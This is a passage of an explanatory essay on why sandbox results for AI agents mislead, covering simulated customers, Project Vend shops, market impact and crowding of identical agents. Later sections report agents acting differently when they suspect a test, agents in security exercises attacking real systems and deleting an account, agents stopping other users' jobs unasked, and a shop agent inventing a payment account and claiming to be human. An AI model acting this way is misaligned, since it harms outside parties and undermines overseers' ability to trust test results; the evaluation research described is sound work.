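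A simulator without informed traders hides this loss. Suppose each fill earns 1 cent a share against an uninformed trader and loses 3 cents a share against an informed one. The simulator shows a profit of 1 cent a share. If 30% of the real fills are against informed traders, the result is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3, or a loss of 0.2 cents a share. The strategy breaks even at 25%.

The relevant number is the share of fills that come from informed traders, which can be higher than their share of all traders. If 20% of traders are informed and they accept the offer twice as often as the others, they account for a third of the fills.

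The same arithmetic applies to the refund shop. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 live requests come from honest customers and earn the shop $2 each, as in the sandbox. The other 50 each claim $80 that the shop doesn't owe. If the agent refuses 25 of these, saving $5 each time, and pays the other 25, the shop's total gain falls from $2,000 to $25.

### How people differ from simulated customers

Even honest customers are harder to serve than simulated ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 recruited people with 31 language models as the customer in τ-Bench's 165 retail and airline tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 each time.

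They divide the gap into behavior and evaluation. The behavioral gap covers how customers write, when they give information, how they deal with uncertainty, and how they react when something goes wrong. The differences were large for GPT-4o, a common choice of simulator:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
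| Expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switched to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

One person who wanted to return an air purifier gave details only when asked and took eight turns. GPT-4o finished the same task in three.

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people. It scored lower with four models trained specially to imitate users or sound human, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the task instructions. One of them sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. On a scale of 0 to 100 for resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic simulators.

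The evaluation gap is about who decides whether the agent did well. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's manner far more generously than people did. When the benchmark's automatic grader failed a conversation, people still considered it a success 70.6% of the time, about as often as when the grader passed it. But customers aren't ideal judges either, since someone who gets a refund against the shop's policy will probably call that a success.

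The human figure of 63.6% may itself be too high for ordinary customers. The researchers used a language model to screen out conversations in which participants played their part poorly, and a shop can't screen out careless customers.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports the τ-Bench comparison that Caban cites. GPT-4o, the agent being tested, succeeded between 67.0% and 75.9% of the time depending on the simulator, which is the 9-point spread. The researchers then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria take the simulator's place on 18 of the tasks. With the American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

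Most of that apparent fall of more than 20 points comes from the choice of tasks. The researchers picked three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks that GPT-4o never completed in five runs with a simulated customer to tasks it completed every time. The simulated average for these 18 tasks was therefore 50% by design, and the overall gap was only about 5 points.

The gaps were much larger at particular difficulty levels. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the hardest tasks, compared with 0% in simulation, and with 39.0% of people on moderately difficult tasks, compared with 60% in simulation.

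Luck could explain part of the result for hard tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, and a score of zero can't fall any further in later runs. Luck is less likely to explain the result for moderate tasks, because a second set of simulated runs would probably have scored near 60% again, though each level had only three tasks.

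The simulator's accuracy also depended on which people it stood in for. American speakers of standard English had a success rate of 50.6%, almost exactly the simulated average, compared with 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among participants over 55, the rates were 52.1% for standard English speakers and 33.4% for AAVE speakers, though the AAVE group had only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and could easily be due to chance. Participants aged 18–34 had success rates of 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria.

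A developer who relies on simulated customers may also fix the wrong problems. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures but 24.5% of those with people, where most failures began with the customer misunderstanding or skipping part of the task. An agent that checks what the customer meant might prevent many of these failures, but checking does little to raise its score in a sandbox where the customers are precise.

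Participants in both studies were role-playing and could not keep any refund they talked the agent into, so the measured gaps include the effects of confusion and impatience but not adverse selection.

### A vending machine in simulation and in an office

The best-known case of customers exploiting an agent began as a simulation. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and pay a fee of $2 a day. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies.

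The simulator used a formula for its customers, so they could buy less when prices rose but couldn't ask for a discount. For each product, GPT-4o supplied a normal price, a base number of daily sales and an estimate of how much sales would fall if the price rose. The simulator then adjusted sales for the weather, the day of the week, the month and the range of products.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing five runs with an average of $2,217.93 in cash and stock. The one person who tried the task finished with $844.05. But the model was much less consistent. In one run it treated orders as delivered before they had arrived, declared the business closed, and then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

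Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, then worked with Anthropic on a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in 2025 and lost money. Employees could message the agent, and they soon talked it into giving out discount codes and free items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. The cubes became a craze, and the agent sold them for less than it had paid.

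The agent also made mistakes without any pressure from customers. It passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, and for a time it told people to send payments to an account it had made up. For about a day it also claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders while wearing a blue blazer. The simulation had shown some signs of breakdowns like this, but no sign that the agent would give the discounts.

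The two results don't measure what real customers cost the shop, because the office used a newer model, different tools and different products. The office customers were also unusual. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that people at most sites tried to trick the agent several times a day. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of that credit.

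### What the fixes changed

For the second phase, Anthropic moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, gave the agent better tools, and added machines in New York and London. It also added a second agent to manage the first. Weeks that ended in a loss became rare, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). The changes worked better against some problems than others:

| Problem in the first phase | Change | What happened |
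|---|---|---|
| Special orders sold below cost | The agent could always see what it had paid, and had to research prices and delivery times before quoting | Prices and delivery estimates became more realistic, and some metal cubes made a profit |
| Discounts and free items | An AI manager with sales targets, and later firmer instructions | After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled |

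The first problem came largely from missing information, which a tool and a checklist could supply. The second was closer to adverse selection, because the customers could change their approach when the agent did. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague pointed out that American law bans such contracts. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the manager, and the agent eventually announced that a staff member was the new chief executive.

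The manager was a weak safeguard because it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. A shop that uses one language model to approve another's refunds could have the same problem.

Part of the improvement may have come from easier customers. Anthropic says employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals. In the trading example, if informed fills dropped from 30% to 20%, a loss of 0.2 cents would become a gain of 0.2 cents with no change in strategy.

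Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try to exploit the agent. It started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that the reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt. The reporters tried the set-ups from both phases, so not all the losses are evidence against the fixes. But the losses do show that a quiet month with familiar customers is weak evidence of how an agent will handle new ones.

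Andon Labs also used what it had learned to make the simulation harder. The additions include dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a version called Arena, several agents run their own machines and compete, according to *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a range of simulated-shop benchmarks. In a competitive test covered by Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. These counterparties are much closer to real ones than a sales formula is, but none of them stands in for a reporter who has spare time and a story to write.

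### When the customers don't come

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a store called Andon Market in San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that an agent named Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, and that Luna predicted a profit within three months. Five months after the store opened, $60,000 of the money was left. A reporter quoted by Slashdot found nobody else in the store on a sunny weekday afternoon and wrote that sales were far below the cost of running the AI.

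An AI-run café in Stockholm has struggled too. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that the café's agent, Mona, bought 120 eggs in its first week of ordering stock, although the kitchen had no stove. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

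In the original Vending-Bench, customers turned up as long as the machine had stock at reasonable prices. A real shop has to attract customers, so the simulation left out part of the job. Human managers also lose money on new shops, so without a similar shop run by a person for comparison, we can't tell how much of these losses is due to the agents.

### Building a harder simulated customer

The refund shop can make its simulated customers more realistic by basing them on recorded conversations. The recordings show how people phrase a complaint, which details they forget and when they give up. The shop should set some of them aside to test the simulated customers against, because changes that sound sensible can backfire. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44%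 to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, against 6% for people, and the overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Old records also have gaps that tuning can't fill. The customers in them mostly dealt with human staff and may treat an agent differently. A fraud that staff never noticed appears as an ordinary refund, so a simulator built from those records would treat the fraudster as an honest customer.

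To find out how the shop's agent handles dishonest customers, the shop can pay people to exploit the agent in the sandbox. The refunds would be fake, but testers could earn a real bounty for each one they shouldn't have received, which gives them a reason to keep trying after the obvious tricks fail.

The shop needs more than their success rate to forecast losses, though, because most customers don't try to cheat. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts succeed. If 2% of live customers try something similar, the agent will make a bad payment on 0.4% of requests. At $80 per bad payment, that costs an average of 32 cents per request. If 10% try, the cost is $1.60, or most of the $2.00 the shop expected to earn. The testers can't tell the shop what share of customers will try, and that share may grow as customers learn what works. Testers also run out of ideas, as Anthropic's employees did, so the shop should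 bring in new testers from time to time.

Using several simulators is the easiest improvement. If one agent beats another with every simulated customer, the ranking probably doesn't depend on the quirks of a single model. But simulators can share an error, as the two smart-home simulators did, and most of the 31 models made the agent look too good. Caban similarly argues that graders' agreement on a distorted conversation doesn't make the result valid. Picking the harshest simulator doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent may score low with it only because the simulator can't follow the task, as seems to have happened with the specially trained models.

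Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of agents holds. For a single agent, 100 conversations with people give a margin of error of about 9 points. That is enough to detect a 14-point gap, like the largest in the Zhou study, but not the 5-point gap that Seshadri and colleagues found.

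## Estimate how the surroundings react to the agent

An agent that serves 100 real customers well may do worse with 10,000, because at that scale it can change the conditions it works in. It may use up a manager's time, or customers may learn which stories get a refund. Traders have for decades measured a version of this problem called market impact, the price movement that their own orders cause. Impact limits a strategy's capacity, the scale beyond which trading more adds no profit. A backtest can't find that limit unless its designer includes an estimate of impact.

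### Why replayed prices don't react

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the offers waiting for a buyer or seller. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which sellers offer 200 shares at $585.94, 200 at $585.98, 200 at $586.10 and 300 at $586.89. A crude backtest would fill an order for 900 shares at a single price near $585.94. A better one replays the recorded book and fills the order from the lowest offer up, at an average price of $586.30.

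Even the better test gets the next few minutes wrong. In a real market, sellers who saw 900 shares disappear would probably raise their prices, but the replay uses the prices they chose on a day when nobody made that purchase. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) points out that this error grows as the strategy trades more, because the simulated book moves further from the recorded one. In *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026), a replay filled a strategy's orders but assumed the rest of the market behaved as if those orders weren't there. The paper calls that assumption mild when the strategy made up 4.5% of trading and strained at 6.9%.

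Balch and colleagues also describe an alternative, in which simple trading programs respond to the strategy's orders in an artificial market. Prices in this market react to the strategy, but it's unclear whether they react realistically. A refund sandbox with simulated customers has the same weakness. Researchers have to study real orders to find out how much prices react.

### The square-root law

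Many studies of real orders have arrived at roughly the same formula:

cost = Y × daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume)

The cost is the percentage the price has moved by the end of the order, and Y is a constant near 1. An order four times as large moves the price twice as far. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026) report in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* that the formula holds across many kinds of markets, typically for orders up to about 10% of daily volume.

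Large investors split their orders into many small ones, but how fast they trade seems to have little effect on the total impact. An order that makes up 1% of trading while it runs has about the same impact as one of the same size that makes up 0.1% and takes ten times as long. The review *Order flow and price formation* (2021) lists six studies that broadly support the law, though one of them also found deviations from it.

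Much of the early evidence came from the private records of a few investment firms, which may not be typical. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, instead used the orders of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. Their estimates of the exponent, which is 0.5 for a square root, averaged 0.489 across 2,299 samples of individual stocks. The same method also gave 0.489 on simulated prices with an exponent of exactly 0.5, so the small shortfall probably comes from the method. The exponent varied between stocks about as much as it would by chance. Estimates for 1,293 individual traders averaged 0.493, which suggests that few traders are skilled enough to avoid the law.

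The exchange's records don't show which small orders belonged together, so Sato and Kanazawa assumed that a trader's successive purchases of a stock were one large order. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) had to reconstruct orders from anonymous data on Apple shares over 178 trading days. It found that a square-root curve described how market impact grows with order size much better than a straight line did.

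Y is less certain than the exponent. It averaged 0.84 across the Tokyo stocks but 1.50 across the individual traders. For Apple it was 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. Anyone who uses the formula should therefore try several values of Y.

Researchers also disagree about why the law holds. One suggestion was that it only reflects time, because large orders take longer and prices wander by an amount that grows with the square root of time. *Impact is not just volatility* (2019) argues that impact is the average price move in the direction of the order, whereas wandering prices go against the buyer only half the time.

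Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, derives the law from the fact that price changes are hard to predict. If a trader's orders pushed prices in a predictable way, others would trade on the pattern until it disappeared. Bouchaud and colleagues object that the market would have to recognise each trader's habits from anonymous orders. Rare, isolated orders at their own investment firm also seem to follow the law, though on one reading of Bonart's argument they shouldn't. They favor a mechanical cause, in which even a buy order based on no information moves the price because it has to be matched with sellers. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) supports this view with Tokyo data in which the price impact of the small orders also follows a square root, once the market has had time to absorb them.

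In *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) removed one feature at a time from a simulated market. The exponent fell from 0.55 to 0.32 when traders stopped splitting their orders, and to 0.39 when nobody refilled the order book after each trade. If real markets work the same way, the formula could fail in a panic, when dealers stop quoting prices.

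### The most profitable size

Suppose a stock has a daily volatility of 2%, Y is 1, and a strategy earns 0.5% per trade on paper. If $100 million of the stock changes hands each day and the cost of selling is ignored, the results are:

| Order, share of daily volume | Paper profit | Impact cost | Real profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $1,250 | $250 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $5,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| 2.8% | $13,900 | $9,300 | $4,600 |
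| 4% | $20,000 | $16,000 | $4,000 |
| 6.25% | $31,250 | $31,250 | $0 |
| 9% | $45,000 | $54,000 | −$9,000 |

For an order equal to a fraction x of daily volume, the profit per dollar is 0.5% − 2% × √x. It reaches zero when √x is 0.25, or 6.25% of daily volume. Total profit is proportional to x times that amount and peaks when √x is one-sixth, or about 2.8% of daily volume. At that peak, impact reduces the paper profit by two-thirds. Paper profit keeps growing with order size, so it doesn't show when an order is too large.

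At 4% of volume, the trade still earns money on average, but the trader makes $600 less than at 2.8%. Checking whether the average trade is profitable therefore won't reveal that the strategy has grown too large.

Capacity depends on the square of the paper profit, so doubling the profit estimate quadruples the capacity estimate. If a trader picks the best of many backtests and sees a profit of 0.5% when the true profit is 0.25%, the strategy breaks even at 1.6% of daily volume instead of 6.25%. A trader who chose the size that looked ideal, 2.8% of daily volume, would lose about 0.08% on every trade.

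The example makes two simplifications that partly cancel out. It ignores that most of the order trades before the price has moved the full distance, which makes the average cost about two-thirds of what the formula gives. With only this correction, profit would peak at 6.25% of volume and fall to zero at 14%, which is beyond the law's usual range. The example also leaves out the cost of selling. If selling costs as much as buying, including it lowers the peak to 1.6% and the break-even point to 3.5%.

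### When other traders use the same idea

A strategy can also lose its profit because other people copy it. McLean and Pontiff's *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2013) studied 97 variables that academic papers had found to predict stock returns. Compared with the period covered by the original studies, portfolios based on these variables earned on average 26% less between the end of that period and publication, and 58% less after publication.

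Selection bias can explain the first drop but not the second. Nobody used the returns from that interval to choose the predictor, so they should already be free of the luck in the original result. The main change at publication was that other investors could read about the predictor. McLean told Fortune (2012) that investors learn about a strategy from the paper and start to trade on it, which moves prices and makes the strategy less profitable.

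The difference of 32 percentage points is an estimate. Some investors may have seen drafts before publication, so part of the first drop may also have been due to trading. Trading has also become cheaper over the decades, which could have weakened these predictors even if no papers had been published. But two other patterns fit the explanation that investors traded on the papers. Returns were higher for portfolios of risky, hard-to-trade stocks, which are expensive to copy. After publication, the portfolios also moved more closely with those based on other published predictors, as they would if the same investors were trading them all.

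Crowding, where many traders hold similar positions, can also cause sudden losses. In the week of August 6, 2007, many funds that chose stocks with computer models lost heavily, although the market as a whole moved much less. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) simulated a simple strategy of this kind, which lost money for three days and recovered most of the loss on the fourth.

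They concluded that one or more large funds had probably sold in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. The sales pushed down stocks that similar funds owned. Those funds then cut their own positions, which spread the losses. The evidence is indirect because funds keep their holdings secret, but the rapid recovery fits forced selling better than bad news about the companies.

The square-root formula shows how each fund's own test could have missed the danger. In the example above, a fund that buys 1% of daily volume pays 0.2% in impact and keeps 0.3%. If ten funds do this on the same day, they buy 10% of daily volume and move the price by 0.63%. All ten could then lose money on a trade that would have been profitable for any one of them alone.

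### Agents that make the same choice

AI agents may crowd into the same trades more easily than funds do, since thousands of them can run on the same model. DXRG's earlier fleet traded real money in a small market of 12 cryptocurrency tokens, and every agent used the same version of Qwen. Barton and colleagues report that on March 1, 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour. At the peak, they made 441 purchases in a minute. The researchers also counted 3,878 times during the 21-day run when at least ten agents sold the same token within ten minutes.

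The agents' holdings also grew more alike. The average overlap between two portfolios, measured as the share of their combined tokens that both held, rose from 0.30 to 0.47. Some of this increase may be because the contest regularly eliminated the weakest token, which left the agents with fewer to choose from. The shared model may not explain all the herding either, since the owners who wrote the agents' strategies could have been excited about the same token. Barton and colleagues don't report how far the purchases moved that token's price, so the losses from crowding remain unknown.

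A controlled experiment gives better evidence that identical agents can get in each other's way. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose A. The ten that A turned away then all switched to B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. When the counts were hidden, most of the rejected agents tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

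In another version, server A had been out of service and the agents learned that it was working again. Nine jobs remained, enough to fill both servers. With Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine agents chose A in every one of 24 runs, so six jobs finished instead of eight. Each agent had a good reason to choose A, and would have passed if tested alone. But because the others all chose A, each agent had only a two-in-three chance of getting a place there, when it would have been certain of one at B.

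Giving each agent a different number, with no instructions on how to use it, spread the requests across the servers and increased the number of jobs completed for two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A company may therefore be able to reduce crowding with little effort by giving its agents different inputs, though this task is very simple and the fix may not work with every model.

### Separate agents for separate users

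The agents in that experiment couldn't talk to each other. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested agents that could. Each agent served a different user, and all the users needed the same limited resource. The researchers compared these teams with a single agent that served everyone:

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
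|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Test machines before a software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient whose slot they took got a new one. In a fourth setting, where groups arranged a shared food order or booking, the single agent honored one user's particular request about twice as often as the teams did.

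In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. The larger teams had different scenarios, so size may not be the only reason. GPT and Qwen agents instead often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run.

The single agent did better partly because it saw every user's request. When each clinic patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, the gap nearly disappeared for three of the five models. The researchers also designed the scenarios so that not everyone could get what they wanted. The results therefore show what can happen when agents compete for something scarce, but not how often a company's agents will have to compete.

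The remedies varied with the task. For the computing budget, a team leader helped. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95%, higher than the single agent's. For the shared orders, the researchers blocked each agent from checking out until it had read its messages. When they reran episodes in which Opus 5 teams had failed, 73% honored the request with the block and 46% did so without it, so the block accounts for only part of the improvement.

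A company could easily miss all of these problems if it tests one agent with the whole budget to itself, then gives a copy to each of sixteen employees.

### Software flaws that wait for people

In Anthropic's search for security flaws in open-source software, the scarce resource is people's time. Its public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to the software's maintainers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic (2026) gives the larger picture in its disclosure dashboard for November 2:

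| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

According to Cornelißen (2026) in *Glasswing*, the two counts of fixes differ because the dashboard's 629 includes fixes from maintainers who never replied to the report, while the 217 includes only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. Maintainers had therefore fixed between 4% and 12% of the flaws reported to them.

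Finding more flaws has so far done little to raise the number of fixes. Between September 8 and November 2, the number of candidate flaws grew 45%, from 26,153 to 37,966, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The number marked fixed rose only from 202 to 217, while duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670.

 

VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, calls this a failure. That judgment is probably too harsh, because fixes take time and many of the reports were only weeks old. Some reports also didn't warrant a fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports and found that 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor.

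Still, the main limit seems to be how many flaws people can check and fix. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company is short of people to validate the findings. It also notes that the best scores on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. The benchmark has no maintainers who can fall behind, so its scores can keep rising while the number of fixes barely changes.

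The maintainers have also changed their rules. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it was receiving so many from all sources, according to Cornelißen. An agent tested under the old rules would now face a different procedure.

Sending fewer, better reports may help. Cornelißen's own project checks each AI finding and attaches a proof before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 software projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The project is tiny by comparison and its figures are self-reported, but they suggest that careful checking can help the same maintainers fix more flaws.

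### Tasks with no price to move

Most agent tasks have no market price, and for some of them impact doesn't matter. If an agent copies figures from old invoices into a database, for example, the ten-thousandth invoice is no harder than the first, and nobody changes their behavior in response. A sandbox result for that task needs no correction for scale, as long as the invoices stay similar and nobody has to check each one.

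Other tasks do react, because they use something scarce or because people can learn from what the agent does:

| Task | What changes as the agent does more |
|---|---|
| Copying figures from old invoices | Almost nothing |
| Translating product pages | Little, unless a person reviews every page |
| Booking scarce appointments | Each booking leaves fewer for the next customer |
| Reporting software flaws | Maintainers fall behind, and duplicates increase |
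| Sending sales emails | Recipients start to ignore or block them |
| Paying refunds | Approvals pile up, and customers learn what works |

These reactions don't follow a square-root law, and some of them give no early warning. In the trading formula, an order one-tenth the size still has 32% of the impact, so a small live trial can reveal a lot about a large one. But a small trial can miss a queue that would form at full scale. The refund shop's manager can approve 40 large refunds a day and keeps up easily when the agent sends 35. If the agent sends 60, the queue grows by 20 customers every day, but in a trial at a tenth of that scale the agent would send only 6 a day and no queue would build up.

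### Testing at several scales

The refund shop can start by giving the sandbox the same limits as the real business, such as one manager with 40 approvals a day, and then run one, four and sixteen copies of the agent against the same queue. This can become expensive. The full set of scenarios that Paliskara and colleagues plan to release takes about 370 hours to run one after another. The shop can save money by testing only the resources its agents will share.

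The sandbox can't show how real customers or staff will adapt, so the shop also needs to vary the agent's share of requests in live use. It could set the share at 20%, 40% or 60%, changing it from week to week in random order. If the share rose over time, the agent's busiest weeks might coincide with Christmas, and the shop couldn't separate the effect of the larger share from the effect of the season.

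The shop should compare whole weeks with each other, rather than comparing the agent's requests with the staff's requests in the same week. If the agent fills the manager's queue, customers served by staff have to wait too, so both groups would get worse together and comparing them would hide the problem. The shop needs to run each share for several weeks, because even a week with thousands of requests gives only one measurement of how the queue behaves at that share.

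The shop should then look at what the extra requests earned. Suppose the results, scaled up to a month, are:

| Requests handled by the agent | Average gain per request | Total gain | Gain from the last 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $2.00 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 4,000 | $1.50 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| 6,000 | $0.90 | $5,400 | −$600 |

At 6,000 requests, the average request still makes money, but the last 2,000 lost money. The shop should stay near 4,000 or find out what causes the loss. If the cause is the approval queue, a second manager might earn back their salary.

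Changing the agent's share of requests each week won't reveal slow reactions, because customers who learn a trick while the agent handles 60% of requests will still know it the following week, when it handles 20%. To detect slow reactions, the shop can return to the same share after six months and compare the results, using the old sandbox to check whether the requests have become harder.

No single shop can test what happens when many others use the same model. A fraudster who finds wording that works on one shop's agent can try it on all the other shops' agents, much as one fund's sales in August 2007 hurt other funds that had never dealt with it.

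## Check whether the agent acts differently when it thinks nothing is real

A sandbox result carries over to live use only if the agent makes the same choices in both. The agent may behave differently in the sandbox because it has worked out that the money is fake, even if the sandbox has lifelike customers, accurate payment delays and a manager who can approve only 40 refunds a day. People also sometimes behave differently when the money isn't real, and economists have measured the difference.

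### What real money changes in people

In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), Holt and Laury gave people ten choices between a safe lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. In both lotteries, the chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about the average payout would pick the safe lottery four times and then switch, but participants picked it about five times.

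The researchers then multiplied the prizes by 20. People still made about five safe choices on average when these larger prizes were imaginary, but about six when they were real, and about seven when the real prizes were 90 times the original amounts. Choices with imaginary money were therefore a fair guide to how people would play for a few dollars, but a poor one for a few hundred. Other economists objected that everyone had played for small stakes first, which could have affected their later choices. Holt and Laury removed that problem in a new experiment in 2005 and found the same pattern.

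Real stakes don't always change how well people perform. Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 experiments that varied what participants earned, and the most common result was no change in average performance.

People can also be wrong about what they would do. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, asked some participants whether they would give one mouse an electric shock to spare five others, and 66% said yes. Another group faced what they thought was a real decision with live mice, and 84% chose to shock the one mouse.

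Trading guides often blame emotion for the gap between paper and live results, with more confidence than the evidence supports. They say that a trader who calmly follows a rule with play money panics once the losses are real, which surely happens to some people. Lo, Repin and Steenbarger (2005) followed 80 day traders through a five-week training program and found that those who reacted most emotionally to gains and losses had worse results. But losing money also upsets people, so the poor results may have caused the emotion, and the study didn't compare the same traders with and without real money.

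A direct test would have the same traders run one strategy in a practice account and a funded account over the same weeks. The popular claim rarely comes with such a test. Comparing traders before and after they switch to real money isn't enough, because people tend to switch after a good run in practice, and their results would probably fall even if emotion played no part. In the crypto experiment, two conventional machine-learning models also did worse live than on paper, and emotion can't explain their drop.

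### Two errors that can cancel out

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an AI agent can misjudge a sandbox. They bias the result in opposite directions. An agent that suspects someone is testing its conduct may behave better than it would in live use, so the sandbox understates harm. The sandbox overstates harm if the agent thinks its surroundings are fake and does things it would avoid in live use. An agent can make the second error without the first, for example if it believes the whole network in a security exercise is simulated but doesn't suspect that the testers are interested in its conduct.

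Suppose the refund agent makes improper refunds on 4% of requests when it takes everything for real, as it normally would in live use. In the sandbox, its behavior might vary like this:

| What the agent makes of the sandbox | Share of runs | Improper refunds |
|---|---|---|
| A test of its conduct | 30% | 1% |
| Fake, so nobody can get hurt | 15% | 10% |
| Real | 55% | 4% |

The overall rate is 4%, which matches the rate in live use by luck. If the next version of the model treats 60% of runs as tests of its conduct and 5% as harmless fakes, the sandbox rate falls to 2.5%. The shop would think the new version was safer, though its live behavior hadn't changed.

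The agent might also mistake a live system for a sandbox. A high rate of harm in the sandbox would then be a valid warning, because the agent would behave the same way in live use.

### Security tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies and testers found that agents in security tests had acted on real systems. These tests are usually capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. Testers normally switch off the safeguards that would stop a customer from using the model this way.

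OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had accessed the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). That review and a later one turned up four incidents, which Anthropic assessed in September. The instructions had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open:

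| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, and got into one company's live database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and deleted a user's account |
| An internal research model | Broke into an outside system, then stopped when it recognized a real company |
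| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after trying to give up, because the command for ending the task didn't work |

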